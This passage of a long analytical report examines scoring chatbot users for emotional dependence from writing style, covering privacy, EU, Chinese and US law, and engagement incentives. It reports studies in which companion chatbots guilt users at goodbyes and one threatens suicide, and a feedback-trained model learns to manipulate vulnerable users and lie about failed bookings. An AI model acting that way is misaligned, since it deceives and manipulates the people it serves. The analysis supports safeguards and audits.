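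Restricting access needs much stronger evidence. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify high-stakes action. Restricting access after a false alarm could take away the widower's evening company. Even if the detector is right about the student, a restriction could cut her off from the only thing that calms her down, with nothing to replace it. Letting users set their own limits would avoid most of this risk.

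The same caution applies to telling other people. OpenAI already sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and in February 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to notify when they may need support. An alert can make sense when someone may be in immediate danger, because a correct one could help very much. But dependence usually develops slowly enough for the provider to ask the user first.

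## What does this monitoring cost in privacy, and what does the law say?

A provider that uses writing style to score its users for emotional dependence creates information about them that they never chose to share. Even a correct score therefore affects their privacy.

People mostly know what they have told a chatbot. A widower who tells a chatbot about his wife's death knows that he has shared this, and he could have kept it to himself. But he doesn't know how often he writes "I" or what a company might conclude from it, so he can't decide whether to disclose that information.

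Style is also hard to remove. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how people try to limit what language models infer about them, describes browser extensions that highlight personal details in a draft so the user can delete them. Such a tool could help the student remove the name from "I called Anna but she was not at the house", but to hide her use of pronouns, she would have to rewrite that sentence and every other one she sends. Changing the subject would help only partly, because she keeps many of the same habits when she asks about chemistry.

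Function words can identify a writer. In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the rates of words such as "upon" to attribute 12 disputed essays in *The Federalist* to James Madison. Percentages for nine broad categories reveal less than rates for individual words, but if a provider keeps them for years, they may still identify users even after it deletes the names.

### What language models can infer from text

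In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked language models to guess attributes such as location, income and sex from comments on real Reddit profiles. The first guess was right in up to 85% of cases, and one of the first three was right in up to 95%. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) warns that models can work out someone's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation, and finds that only 5.8% of published work deals with such indirect inference.

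These figures do not show how much of the accuracy comes from style. Someone who complains about a particular tram line reveals their city whatever pronouns they use. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) likewise tells its model to use meaning, context and style together, and compares the guesses before and after anonymisation. To isolate style, researchers would have to delete the content words and see what the model could still guess.

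The same paper points out that models can combine weak signals from across a text. Suppose ten unrelated features of people's writing each separate anxious users from others by 0.2 standard deviations, too little to be useful alone. Together they separate the groups by 0.2 × √10, or 0.63 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.58 assumed for the pronoun marker. Real features overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

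An attacker may not need much text either. *InferPriv* (2026) gives a model a single outgoing message, without the sender's stored memories or the original task, and allows it three guesses at the private fact behind the message. If the message requests transport, for example, a disability that explains the request would count as a private fact, but not the request itself.

Emotional dependence is harder to infer than the city where a user lives, partly because questionnaires define dependence differently. For now, a company is more likely to treat a poor guess from a style score as fact than to learn a secret from it. More accurate scores would produce fewer false alarms but reveal more about the people they flag.

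### Is counting private if nobody reads the messages?

A provider could argue, with some justification, that counting function words is private because no employee reads the messages. The widower would probably mind a stranger reading about his wife much more than a program counting his pronouns, and nobody could reconstruct his messages from nine percentages.

But the argument covers only how the provider obtains the score. A laboratory machine can test a blood sample without anyone looking at it, and the result is still private. The widower's account now has a label that employees, hackers or a court might see, and that could change how the chatbot responds to him.

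Counting words is also less private than it sounds, because a model would probably have to read the messages first to filter out pasted text and role play.

### Studying groups instead of individuals

One safeguard is to analyse conversations only in groups. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) removes personal details and sets a minimum group size. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a model first extracts key attributes from each chat, such as the user's request. The system then groups similar chats and discards groups that are too small, for instance those with fewer than 50 chats. A model summarises each remaining group, and another rates the summary's privacy from 1 to 5.

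This way, a provider could learn that late-night requests for reassurance rose after an update, without learning who sent them. It could change the update, but it couldn't offer help to the student. The minimum group size also hides small populations. If 0.15% of users are dependent and a group needs 50 people, a language community must have about 33,000 users before its dependent members can form their own group.

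Clio does not guarantee privacy. *Urania* (2025) calls its protections heuristic, and *CLIOPATRA* studies how an attacker could extract private information from the summaries. *Urania* instead tries to produce similar summaries with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about any one person:

P(result with the user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same limit applies when the two sides are swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, because the result depends less on whether the user's data were included.

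A standard method for a count of users is to add random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. With ε = 1, that is about 1.4 users, which hardly matters when the good test flags 51,125 people out of a million.

The same protection makes a flag on one person nearly useless, because differential privacy hides what a provider would need to know to help that person. With ε = 1, a program can at best report the true flag 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. For the good test at a base rate of 0.15%, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 2.3% to 0.3%. Unless the user's own device adds the noise, it protects only the results, and the company still has the messages.

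### Safeguards that still allow individual help

The user's phone could calculate the score and store it locally. The comparison with random partners makes this harder because it uses the assistant's replies to other people, which the provider shouldn't send to the user's phone. The provider could instead send average function-word rates for each topic. The phone could then offer the user a questionnaire without telling the provider.

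With this arrangement, the provider couldn't easily check whether the offers help, or whether the score wrongly flags autistic users more often than others. The arrangement also doesn't hide the conversation if the chatbot runs on the provider's servers, because the messages go there anyway.

Keeping messages only briefly limits the damage from a leak but removes the history that a style score needs. If a provider deletes messages after 30 days, someone who sends two messages of typical length a week will never fill a 500-word block. The provider could delete the messages and keep the word counts, but those counts are the profile that raises the privacy concern. With short retention, the provider could still help someone in immediate distress, because it doesn't need earlier messages to recognize one about suicide.

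An opt-in system that shows people their own scores makes it possible to help individuals and lets them decide whether to tell anyone else. It will miss many of the people who most need it, because those who hide their chatbot use are unlikely to volunteer. Seeing the score may also change how people write. For example, the student might avoid "I" to keep her score down. The widower might worry about a score that means very little, so the app should show how often the score is wrong.

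The best arrangement is probably an opt-in score on the user's device, with group-level analysis to find out whether the product itself is causing problems. Since style scores are so inaccurate at present, the device could first offer something simpler, such as a private questionnaire that anyone can take.

### Could monitoring deter people from seeking support?

Some people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor or a friend, because they don't expect it to judge or report them. If they learn that the app looks for signs of dependence, they may say less or stop using it. The effect could extend to people who only want help with homework, because style monitoring works on any subject and users can't avoid it by staying away from certain topics, as they can with a content classifier.

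We don't know how many people would react this way, but it wouldn't take many to offset the benefit. The good test found 1,200 dependent users among a million. If 50,000 of the million are depressed and monitoring deters 2.4% of them from seeking support, that is also 1,200 people. Some of them might talk to a friend instead and be better off, while others might talk to nobody.

Keeping the monitoring secret would prevent this effect only until someone revealed it, and would then probably make the effect worse. Secret monitoring would also be illegal in the EU.

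### Inferred health data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers dependence scores because they are information about identifiable people. A provider must tell users that it is scoring them and, in most cases, give them a copy of their data if they ask. Article 9 also prohibits companies from processing sensitive data, including data about health, unless an exception applies, such as the user's explicit consent.

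Health data includes information about mental health, even if the user never stated it. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that a partner's name can count as sensitive data if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court added that Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct. The prohibition can therefore apply to a provider even if most of its flags are wrong.

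It is harder to say whether dependence on a chatbot is a matter of health. Such dependence is not an established diagnosis, and a label such as "strongly attached" might describe a preference. But the definition of dependence includes compulsion and harm, and one common questionnaire uses criteria adapted from those for gaming disorder. A table of pronoun rates alone is probably not health data, but a label such as "likely dependent" or "possibly depressed" probably is, especially if the provider uses it to decide who needs mental health support. If the label is health data, explicit consent is the most obvious legal basis, which makes an opt-in system close to a requirement in the EU.

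Scoring people can break the law even when the scores fall outside Article 9. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which Budapest Bank used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. The Hungarian data protection authority treated the results as ordinary personal data but found that the bank had breached several of the GDPR's main principles. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in the recordings.

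### Does the AI Act cover typed text?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on emotion recognition, but they probably don't cover a score calculated from typed messages. Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". It defines biometric data as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

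Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that infers emotions from typed text does not use biometric data, even if it uses stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style. The draft describes behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills, so a system that infers emotions from how someone presses the keys does use biometric data.

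The draft's example is about the tone of an article, whereas a dependence score would follow one person's messages for months, so a court could distinguish the two. But the Commission's earlier guidelines on banned practices also exclude emotions inferred from written text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so the exclusion looks deliberate.

The Act's extra protections depend on this biometric definition of emotion recognition. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it, and European Commission guidelines (2026) confirm that the same definition applies to this duty. Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban also counts as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports an agreement in principle in May 2026 to defer the duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

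According to the draft guidelines, the Act does not specifically classify language-based companions as high-risk, but a companion might qualify if its maker intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. The widower could therefore gain protection by talking to his companion instead of typing, even though his relationship with it would be the same.

The scientific case for this distinction is weak. The draft guidelines criticise emotion recognition for its limited reliability and for generalising poorly across cultures, and both criticisms apply to pronoun counts. A better argument for it is that people can choose their words more easily than their facial expressions, although this hardly applies to function words such as pronouns.

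### Laws that require providers to notice dependence or distress

While the GDPR restricts monitoring, laws in China, California and New York give companion providers reasons to do more of it.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since 15 July 2026 | Approved 13 October 2025, with annual reports from July 2027 | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| What the provider must respond to | Over-dependence, extreme emotions, and threats to life or property | Expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm | Expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm |
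| Does it require detection? | Implied for dependence | Implied for suicidal ideation and self-harm | Explicit for suicidal ideation and self-harm |
| Required response | Reminder that the content comes from AI; emergency help in serious cases | Referral to crisis services | Referral to crisis services |

Only China's rules mention dependence. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The widower's companion app would fall under them, but a programmer's coding assistant would not, unless it also offered such interaction.

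In the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the *Interim Measures* (2026), Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn users about the risk of over-dependence. Article 18 requires a provider that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction in a user to remind them, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the content comes from AI. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind the user to watch the time, whether or not they show signs of dependence.

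The Cyberspace Administration of China's earlier draft of the measures (2025) would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. The final text omits the duty to assess everyone's dependence, but Article 10 still implies some form of detection, because a provider can hardly warn people about over-dependence without looking for it.

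The measures don't specify a method, so a provider could probably comply without analyzing writing style, by looking at hours of use and what people say about the chatbot. The pop-up is mild enough that triggering it with an inaccurate test is acceptable, but it may do little good, since the widower already knows that his companion is an AI.

The rules for emergencies are much more intrusive. Providers must collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact when users register. If a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening crisis, such as a suicide attempt, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and notify that contact. Article 13 requires providers to protect users' privacy when identifying risks. Article 16 requires them to let users copy and delete their chat histories, and restricts sharing with third parties.

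California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. Operators have to detect such messages to make these referrals, although no separate clause requires detection. The law firm ZwillGen thinks operators may need real-time monitoring.

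From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation. The reports must not include users' personal information. Operators must also measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods", although the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

New York's law is more explicit. Its section on *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation and expressions of self-harm. If the system detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service. Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to the lawyer Adine Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Two days of violations could therefore cost about as much as the maximum fine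 of 200,000 yuan under China's measures, although the Chinese authorities can also order a service to close.

Unlike the EU, New York includes text in its definition of emotion recognition. The copy of the law in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines "emotional recognition algorithms" as AI that interprets emotional signals in text, audio or video. The law uses the term only to help describe which products count as AI companions. It neither requires companions to use such algorithms nor restricts their use.

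The duties in both American laws depend on what users express. A content classifier can look for messages about suicide, but a rise in "I" words would be too vague to justify a referral. Neither law gives a provider a reason to keep months of pronoun counts.

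## Could the same scores be used to keep people engaged?

A dependence score would show a provider which users are likely to find it hard to leave. The provider could use the score to help those users, but most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, which gives their providers a reason to keep people chatting. A company could use the scores for engagement optimisation, which means tuning a product so that people use it more often or for longer. It could send offers and pleas to high scorers, or train its chatbot to write replies that raise the score. It could also make the chatbot imitate each user's style in the hope of building rapport.

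### Targeting users who find it hard to leave

A score that is too inaccurate for deciding whom to help may still be accurate enough for deciding whom to sell to. Suppose 8% of the most anxiously attached quarter of users would accept a paid upgrade, compared with 4% of everyone else. If a company offers the upgrade to users at random, 5% accept. If it instead picks the quarter who use "I" words most, about 37% of them would also be in the anxious quarter, and 5.5% accept. The company makes about 10% more sales from the same number of offers, and users it picks by mistake can simply ignore the message.

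Nobody seems to have tested whether anxious users buy more. Wang and colleagues found that anxious users trusted ChatGPT more and were more likely to report changing their behaviour because of it, but the questions were about how they wrote and learned. The researchers consider anxiously attached people a vulnerable group and suggest that regulators may need to limit psychological profiling by AI companies.

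Companion apps may already treat attached users differently without calculating a score. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an analysis of real transcripts, found that Replika offered more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. The finding is exploratory, and attached users may simply have asked for more advice.

If an offer bothers nobody, a company can send it to everyone, so targeting matters more for messages that would drive some users away, such as a plea to stay.

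### Pleas at the moment of goodbye

People often tell a chatbot that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. They then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now".

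The replies used guilt, curiosity or another form of emotional pressure 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used such pressure, so a companion app can work without it.

The users in the audit were simulated and had no history with the chatbot, although the paper's abstract calls their 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells". The audit therefore can't show how an app responds to someone who has used it for a year. It also can't show whether the companies designed the pleas or the models learned them from training data.

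To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. (The neutral reply was worded slightly differently.)

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
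|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint that the chatbot had something more to tell kept people about six times as long as the neutral reply, without making them more inclined to quit. People stayed after the hint because they were curious, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any of the replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

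The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so a company could use it without a dependence score. A score would be more useful for choosing who gets the needy pleas, since these annoy many people. The student who can't calm down without the chatbot might respond to a plea by reassuring it, while someone else would delete the app. The experiments couldn't test this because the participants had only just started using the chatbot.

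More recent evidence comes from long relationships with chatbots. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had become romantically involved with a chatbot as young adults, and 13 also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another had to swear repeatedly that she loved hers. When a third tried to break up with a character on Character.AI, it threatened suicide, and she is now afraid to try another such relationship.

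That character was based on a fictional one with a mental illness, so the model may have been playing the part it was given. The researchers also recruited participants mostly through online communities and personal messages, so the study can't show how common such experiences are. Unlike an experiment with strangers, though, it does show that pleas can affect people who are attached to a chatbot.

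### Training a chatbot on engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually detailed account of optimising chatbots for engagement. It covers 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which is the amount of use among people who used them at all.

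The main training reward came from a model that predicted which replies human annotators would find more engaging. The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and used it to help select replies for further training.

None of this involves a dependence score, but a reward for continuing could have a similar effect. The student continues after almost every reply because she can't stop. Suppose 0.15% of users are dependent and each sends 20 times as many messages as other users. They then write about 2.9% of all messages, and the reward counts replies that keep them talking as successes. Training could then make the chatbot write more of those replies, even though nobody decided to exploit dependent users. Nie and colleagues balanced short and long conversations in the training data, partly for what they call "power user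 retention".

A company that has a dependence score could misuse it by accident. Suppose a team wants to predict who will cancel a subscription and gives its model all the data on each account, including the score. If dependent users rarely cancel, the model will use the score in its predictions. The team might then keep the product features that the model associates with fewer cancellations, without noticing that these features reduce cancellations by making people dependent.

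In simulations, a small minority of vulnerable users was enough to make a model manipulative. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to get positive feedback from simulated users who described personal problems. The background information for 2% of the users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded replies that supported harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage the harmful wishes of these users while giving the others appropriate advice. It learned the same behavior when the researchers left out the statement that the users were gullible.

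The users were simulated, and a real vulnerable person would not reward bad advice so reliably. The models are also old. Newer ones have had more safety training, but they are better at working out what a user is like, so the problem could now be smaller or larger.

*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of delusions associated with AI, summarises an analysis of 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 real users. These users were more likely to continue a conversation after the chatbot expressed romantic interest or endorsed their delusions. A correlation in such an unusual group doesn't show that these messages caused people to stay, but a model trained to predict continuation would still give such messages high scores.

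### Does imitating a user's style work?

If style matching creates rapport instead of merely reflecting it, a company could make its chatbot more appealing by having it copy each user's style. Brandt and Wang (2025) tested this in *The Adaptation Paradox*, a preregistered experiment in which 162 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. In the static condition, the chatbot kept a friendly, moderately formal style. In the adaptive condition, software ran LIWC on the user's last five messages before each reply and turned the result into an instruction, such as to use a casual, friendly tone.

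The adaptive style lowered satisfaction by 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.009) and made the chatbot seem less personal and less humanlike. It did not significantly affect rapport (p = 0.093). Users rated the adaptive chatbot as less adaptive than the static one (3.74 versus 4.14 out of 5). Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive chatbot's changing style made it seem incoherent.

This was a weak test of style matching because average LSM did not differ between the two conditions. Models match their users without being told to, so the static chatbot matched about as well overall, although its LSM fell more during conversations. An instruction to sound casual may also change a chatbot's tone without changing how often it uses articles or prepositions. The three significant drawbacks of the adaptive style are uncertain too, since none would remain significant after a standard correction for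 testing seven outcomes.

Earlier studies were more favourable to matching. Brandt and Wang cite experiments in which a chatbot that matched its users' style made a task feel less demanding or seemed more trustworthy, particularly to people with a considerate, less involved way of talking. Both sets of results could be right if people like a chatbot whose style is consistently similar to theirs but dislike one whose style keeps changing.

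Greater trust doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots that expressed different personalities through their language. The personality affected people's mood and how trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but not people's decisions about donating. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to donate more, so style might have an indirect effect that was too small to detect.

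No published experiment seems to have varied a chatbot's style matching over the weeks that a bond might take to form. The 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did not vary it. The long-term users whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed said they grew closer to companions that took their side and remembered small details from earlier conversations. A company that wanted to increase attachment would probably achieve more by improving its chatbot's memory of users than by matching their language style.

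### Why a safety target can also fail

A company with better intentions might train its chatbot to lower users' dependence scores. This could fail because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

LSM is especially easy to lower. In the earlier worked example, the user and assistant had a score of 0.68. If the assistant's rates of pronouns, articles and negations change to 4%, 10% and 0.5%, the score falls to 0.45, even though the user's rates stay the same.

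A score based only on the user's words is harder to manipulate, but a chatbot can still influence what people write. If it asks the student "What happened next?" instead of "How did you feel?", she will probably use "I" less, but she may still be unable to sleep until it answers. "I" words are only weakly related to attachment anxiety and may be no better a guide to dependence, so training the chatbot could lower the score a great deal without making anyone less dependent.

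On conversations from real users, the reward model scored replies from Meta's twelfth version higher than those from the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. Yet engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well instead of replies that users liked, and they now treat such an unusually high rate as a warning.

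A company using the scores to increase engagement could see a mistake in a week-long test because engagement is easy to measure. Dependence may take months to develop, and measuring it requires a questionnaire. A company trying to reduce dependence could therefore keep lowering its style score for a long time before discovering that its users were no better off.

Safety training can make a model look better without making it safer. When Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to their training data, the model scored better on safety tests but was almost as harmful to vulnerable users as before. In another setting, the model had learned to lie about failed bookings because users disliked hearing about errors. Filtering the lies out of the training data stopped the lying, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking.

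A provider should therefore keep a dependence score out of training and use it only to test the finished model. It should also regularly compare the score with questionnaire answers from a random sample of users. If the score falls but the answers don't improve, the score is no longer a reliable measure of dependence.

### Which safeguards would help?

The most obvious safeguard is to keep dependence scores from the teams responsible for sales, growth and training, and to allow their use only for safety. The rule also needs to cover anything derived from the scores. Otherwise, the sales team could get the same information from a column called "support group 3".

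Separation would make deliberate targeting harder but would not prevent the accidental kind of training, because the product team could still train on the messages. One remedy is to limit how much each user contributes to the training data. In the earlier example, giving every user equal weight would reduce the dependent users' share from 2.9% to 0.15%. Nie and colleagues limited each AI character to 3% of the conversations, but they don't list a per-user limit among their main constraints.

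Access logs can show when an employee looks up the widower's score without a good reason. They are less useful against a program that reads everyone's score each night, because that appears as a single routine entry. To detect misuse by such a program, a log would have to record what each program does with the scores, and someone outside the product team would have to check it.

Outside auditors can test a chatbot without seeing private conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes a test of nine chatbots in which a language model played vulnerable users for about ten turns. But a new account has no dependence score, so this kind of audit would miss a chatbot treating high-scoring users differently. The provider should give auditors test accounts with a dependence score they can set to high or low, and let them send the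 same messages at each setting. If auditors sent 200 goodbye messages at each setting, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise in manipulative replies from 31%, the rate on Replika, to 45%.

An audit needs to cover more than one situation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings, and the rankings from different settings had an average correlation of only 0.055. A model that behaves well in a negotiation may therefore behave badly when someone says goodbye. Auditors should also measure how often a model manipulates separately from how well the manipulation works, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, one of the most blatant pleas had the weakest effect, so counting blatant pleas alone would be misleading.

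Providers should also publish what happens to users after flagging them. They could randomly choose which flagged users receive help and report everyone's later use, spending and questionnaire scores. Outsiders could compare users just above the flagging threshold with users just below it. These two groups should be almost identical, so if those above the threshold receive noticeably more notifications or upgrade offers, the company is probably using the score to sell.

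Lower use after a flag isn't always a good result. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. If a provider responds to a flag by making the widower's companion colder, he may use it less because he is grieving again. The published results should therefore include how people feel as well as how long they chat.

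Some safeguards don't require scoring users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, recommends letting conversations end naturally and not implying that the AI has needs for the user to satisfy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that warns people when a reply may be manipulative, highlights the wording and explains the tactic. The interface assesses the chatbot instead of the user, so it doesn't create a sensitive profile, and a mistaken warning doesn't label anyone as dependent.

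### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

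Unlike the Act's rules on emotion recognition, these bans don't depend on biometric data, so they can apply to typed conversations. They also cover systems that distort behaviour even if that was not the objective, so a company that exploits vulnerable users by accident could still break the law.

But the list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness, grief, attachment anxiety or dependence on a chatbot. The widower might be protected if he is old, and the student if she has a long-term mental illness that counts as a disability. A healthy 35-year-old programmer who becomes dependent after a divorce might have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques, which is harder to apply if nobody at the company intended to manipulate anyone.

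The requirement of significant harm is another obstacle. A plea that keeps someone chatting for an extra minute is unlikely to meet it. According to the Act's recitals, harm can accumulate over time, but a regulator would have to show that months of such pleas had damaged someone's health or finances. That would be hard without data on dependence, which the company may have chosen not to collect.

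Consumer law may apply to some of the same practices. Chen and Hiniker describe a case against Match Group, a dating company that used notifications such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions. A permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission now restricts Match Group's deceptive advertising and requires the company to make cancelling easier. A companion app that messages users that it misses them in order to sell a subscription is doing something similar, although the users know that the sender is a program.

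### The harm of not measuring

Companies can optimise engagement without measuring dependence, so choosing not to measure it would prevent misuse of the scores but leave companies unable to see the harm. If a new version of a chatbot makes some people unable to stop using it, a week-long test will show more messages and more returning users. A company that doesn't measure dependence will then release that version to everyone, and more people will become dependent because of its decision not to measure.

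This is a good reason to measure dependence, but not necessarily to score every user's writing. A provider could send an anonymous questionnaire to a random sample of people using the old and new versions. About 1,600 answers per version would detect an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations. A harm confined to a few people would hardly affect the average. However, with about 16,000 answers per version, an accurate questionnaire could detect a rise in dependence from 0.15% to 0.30% of users. The questionnaire should go out several months after people start using the new version, because dependence usually takes more than a week to develop.
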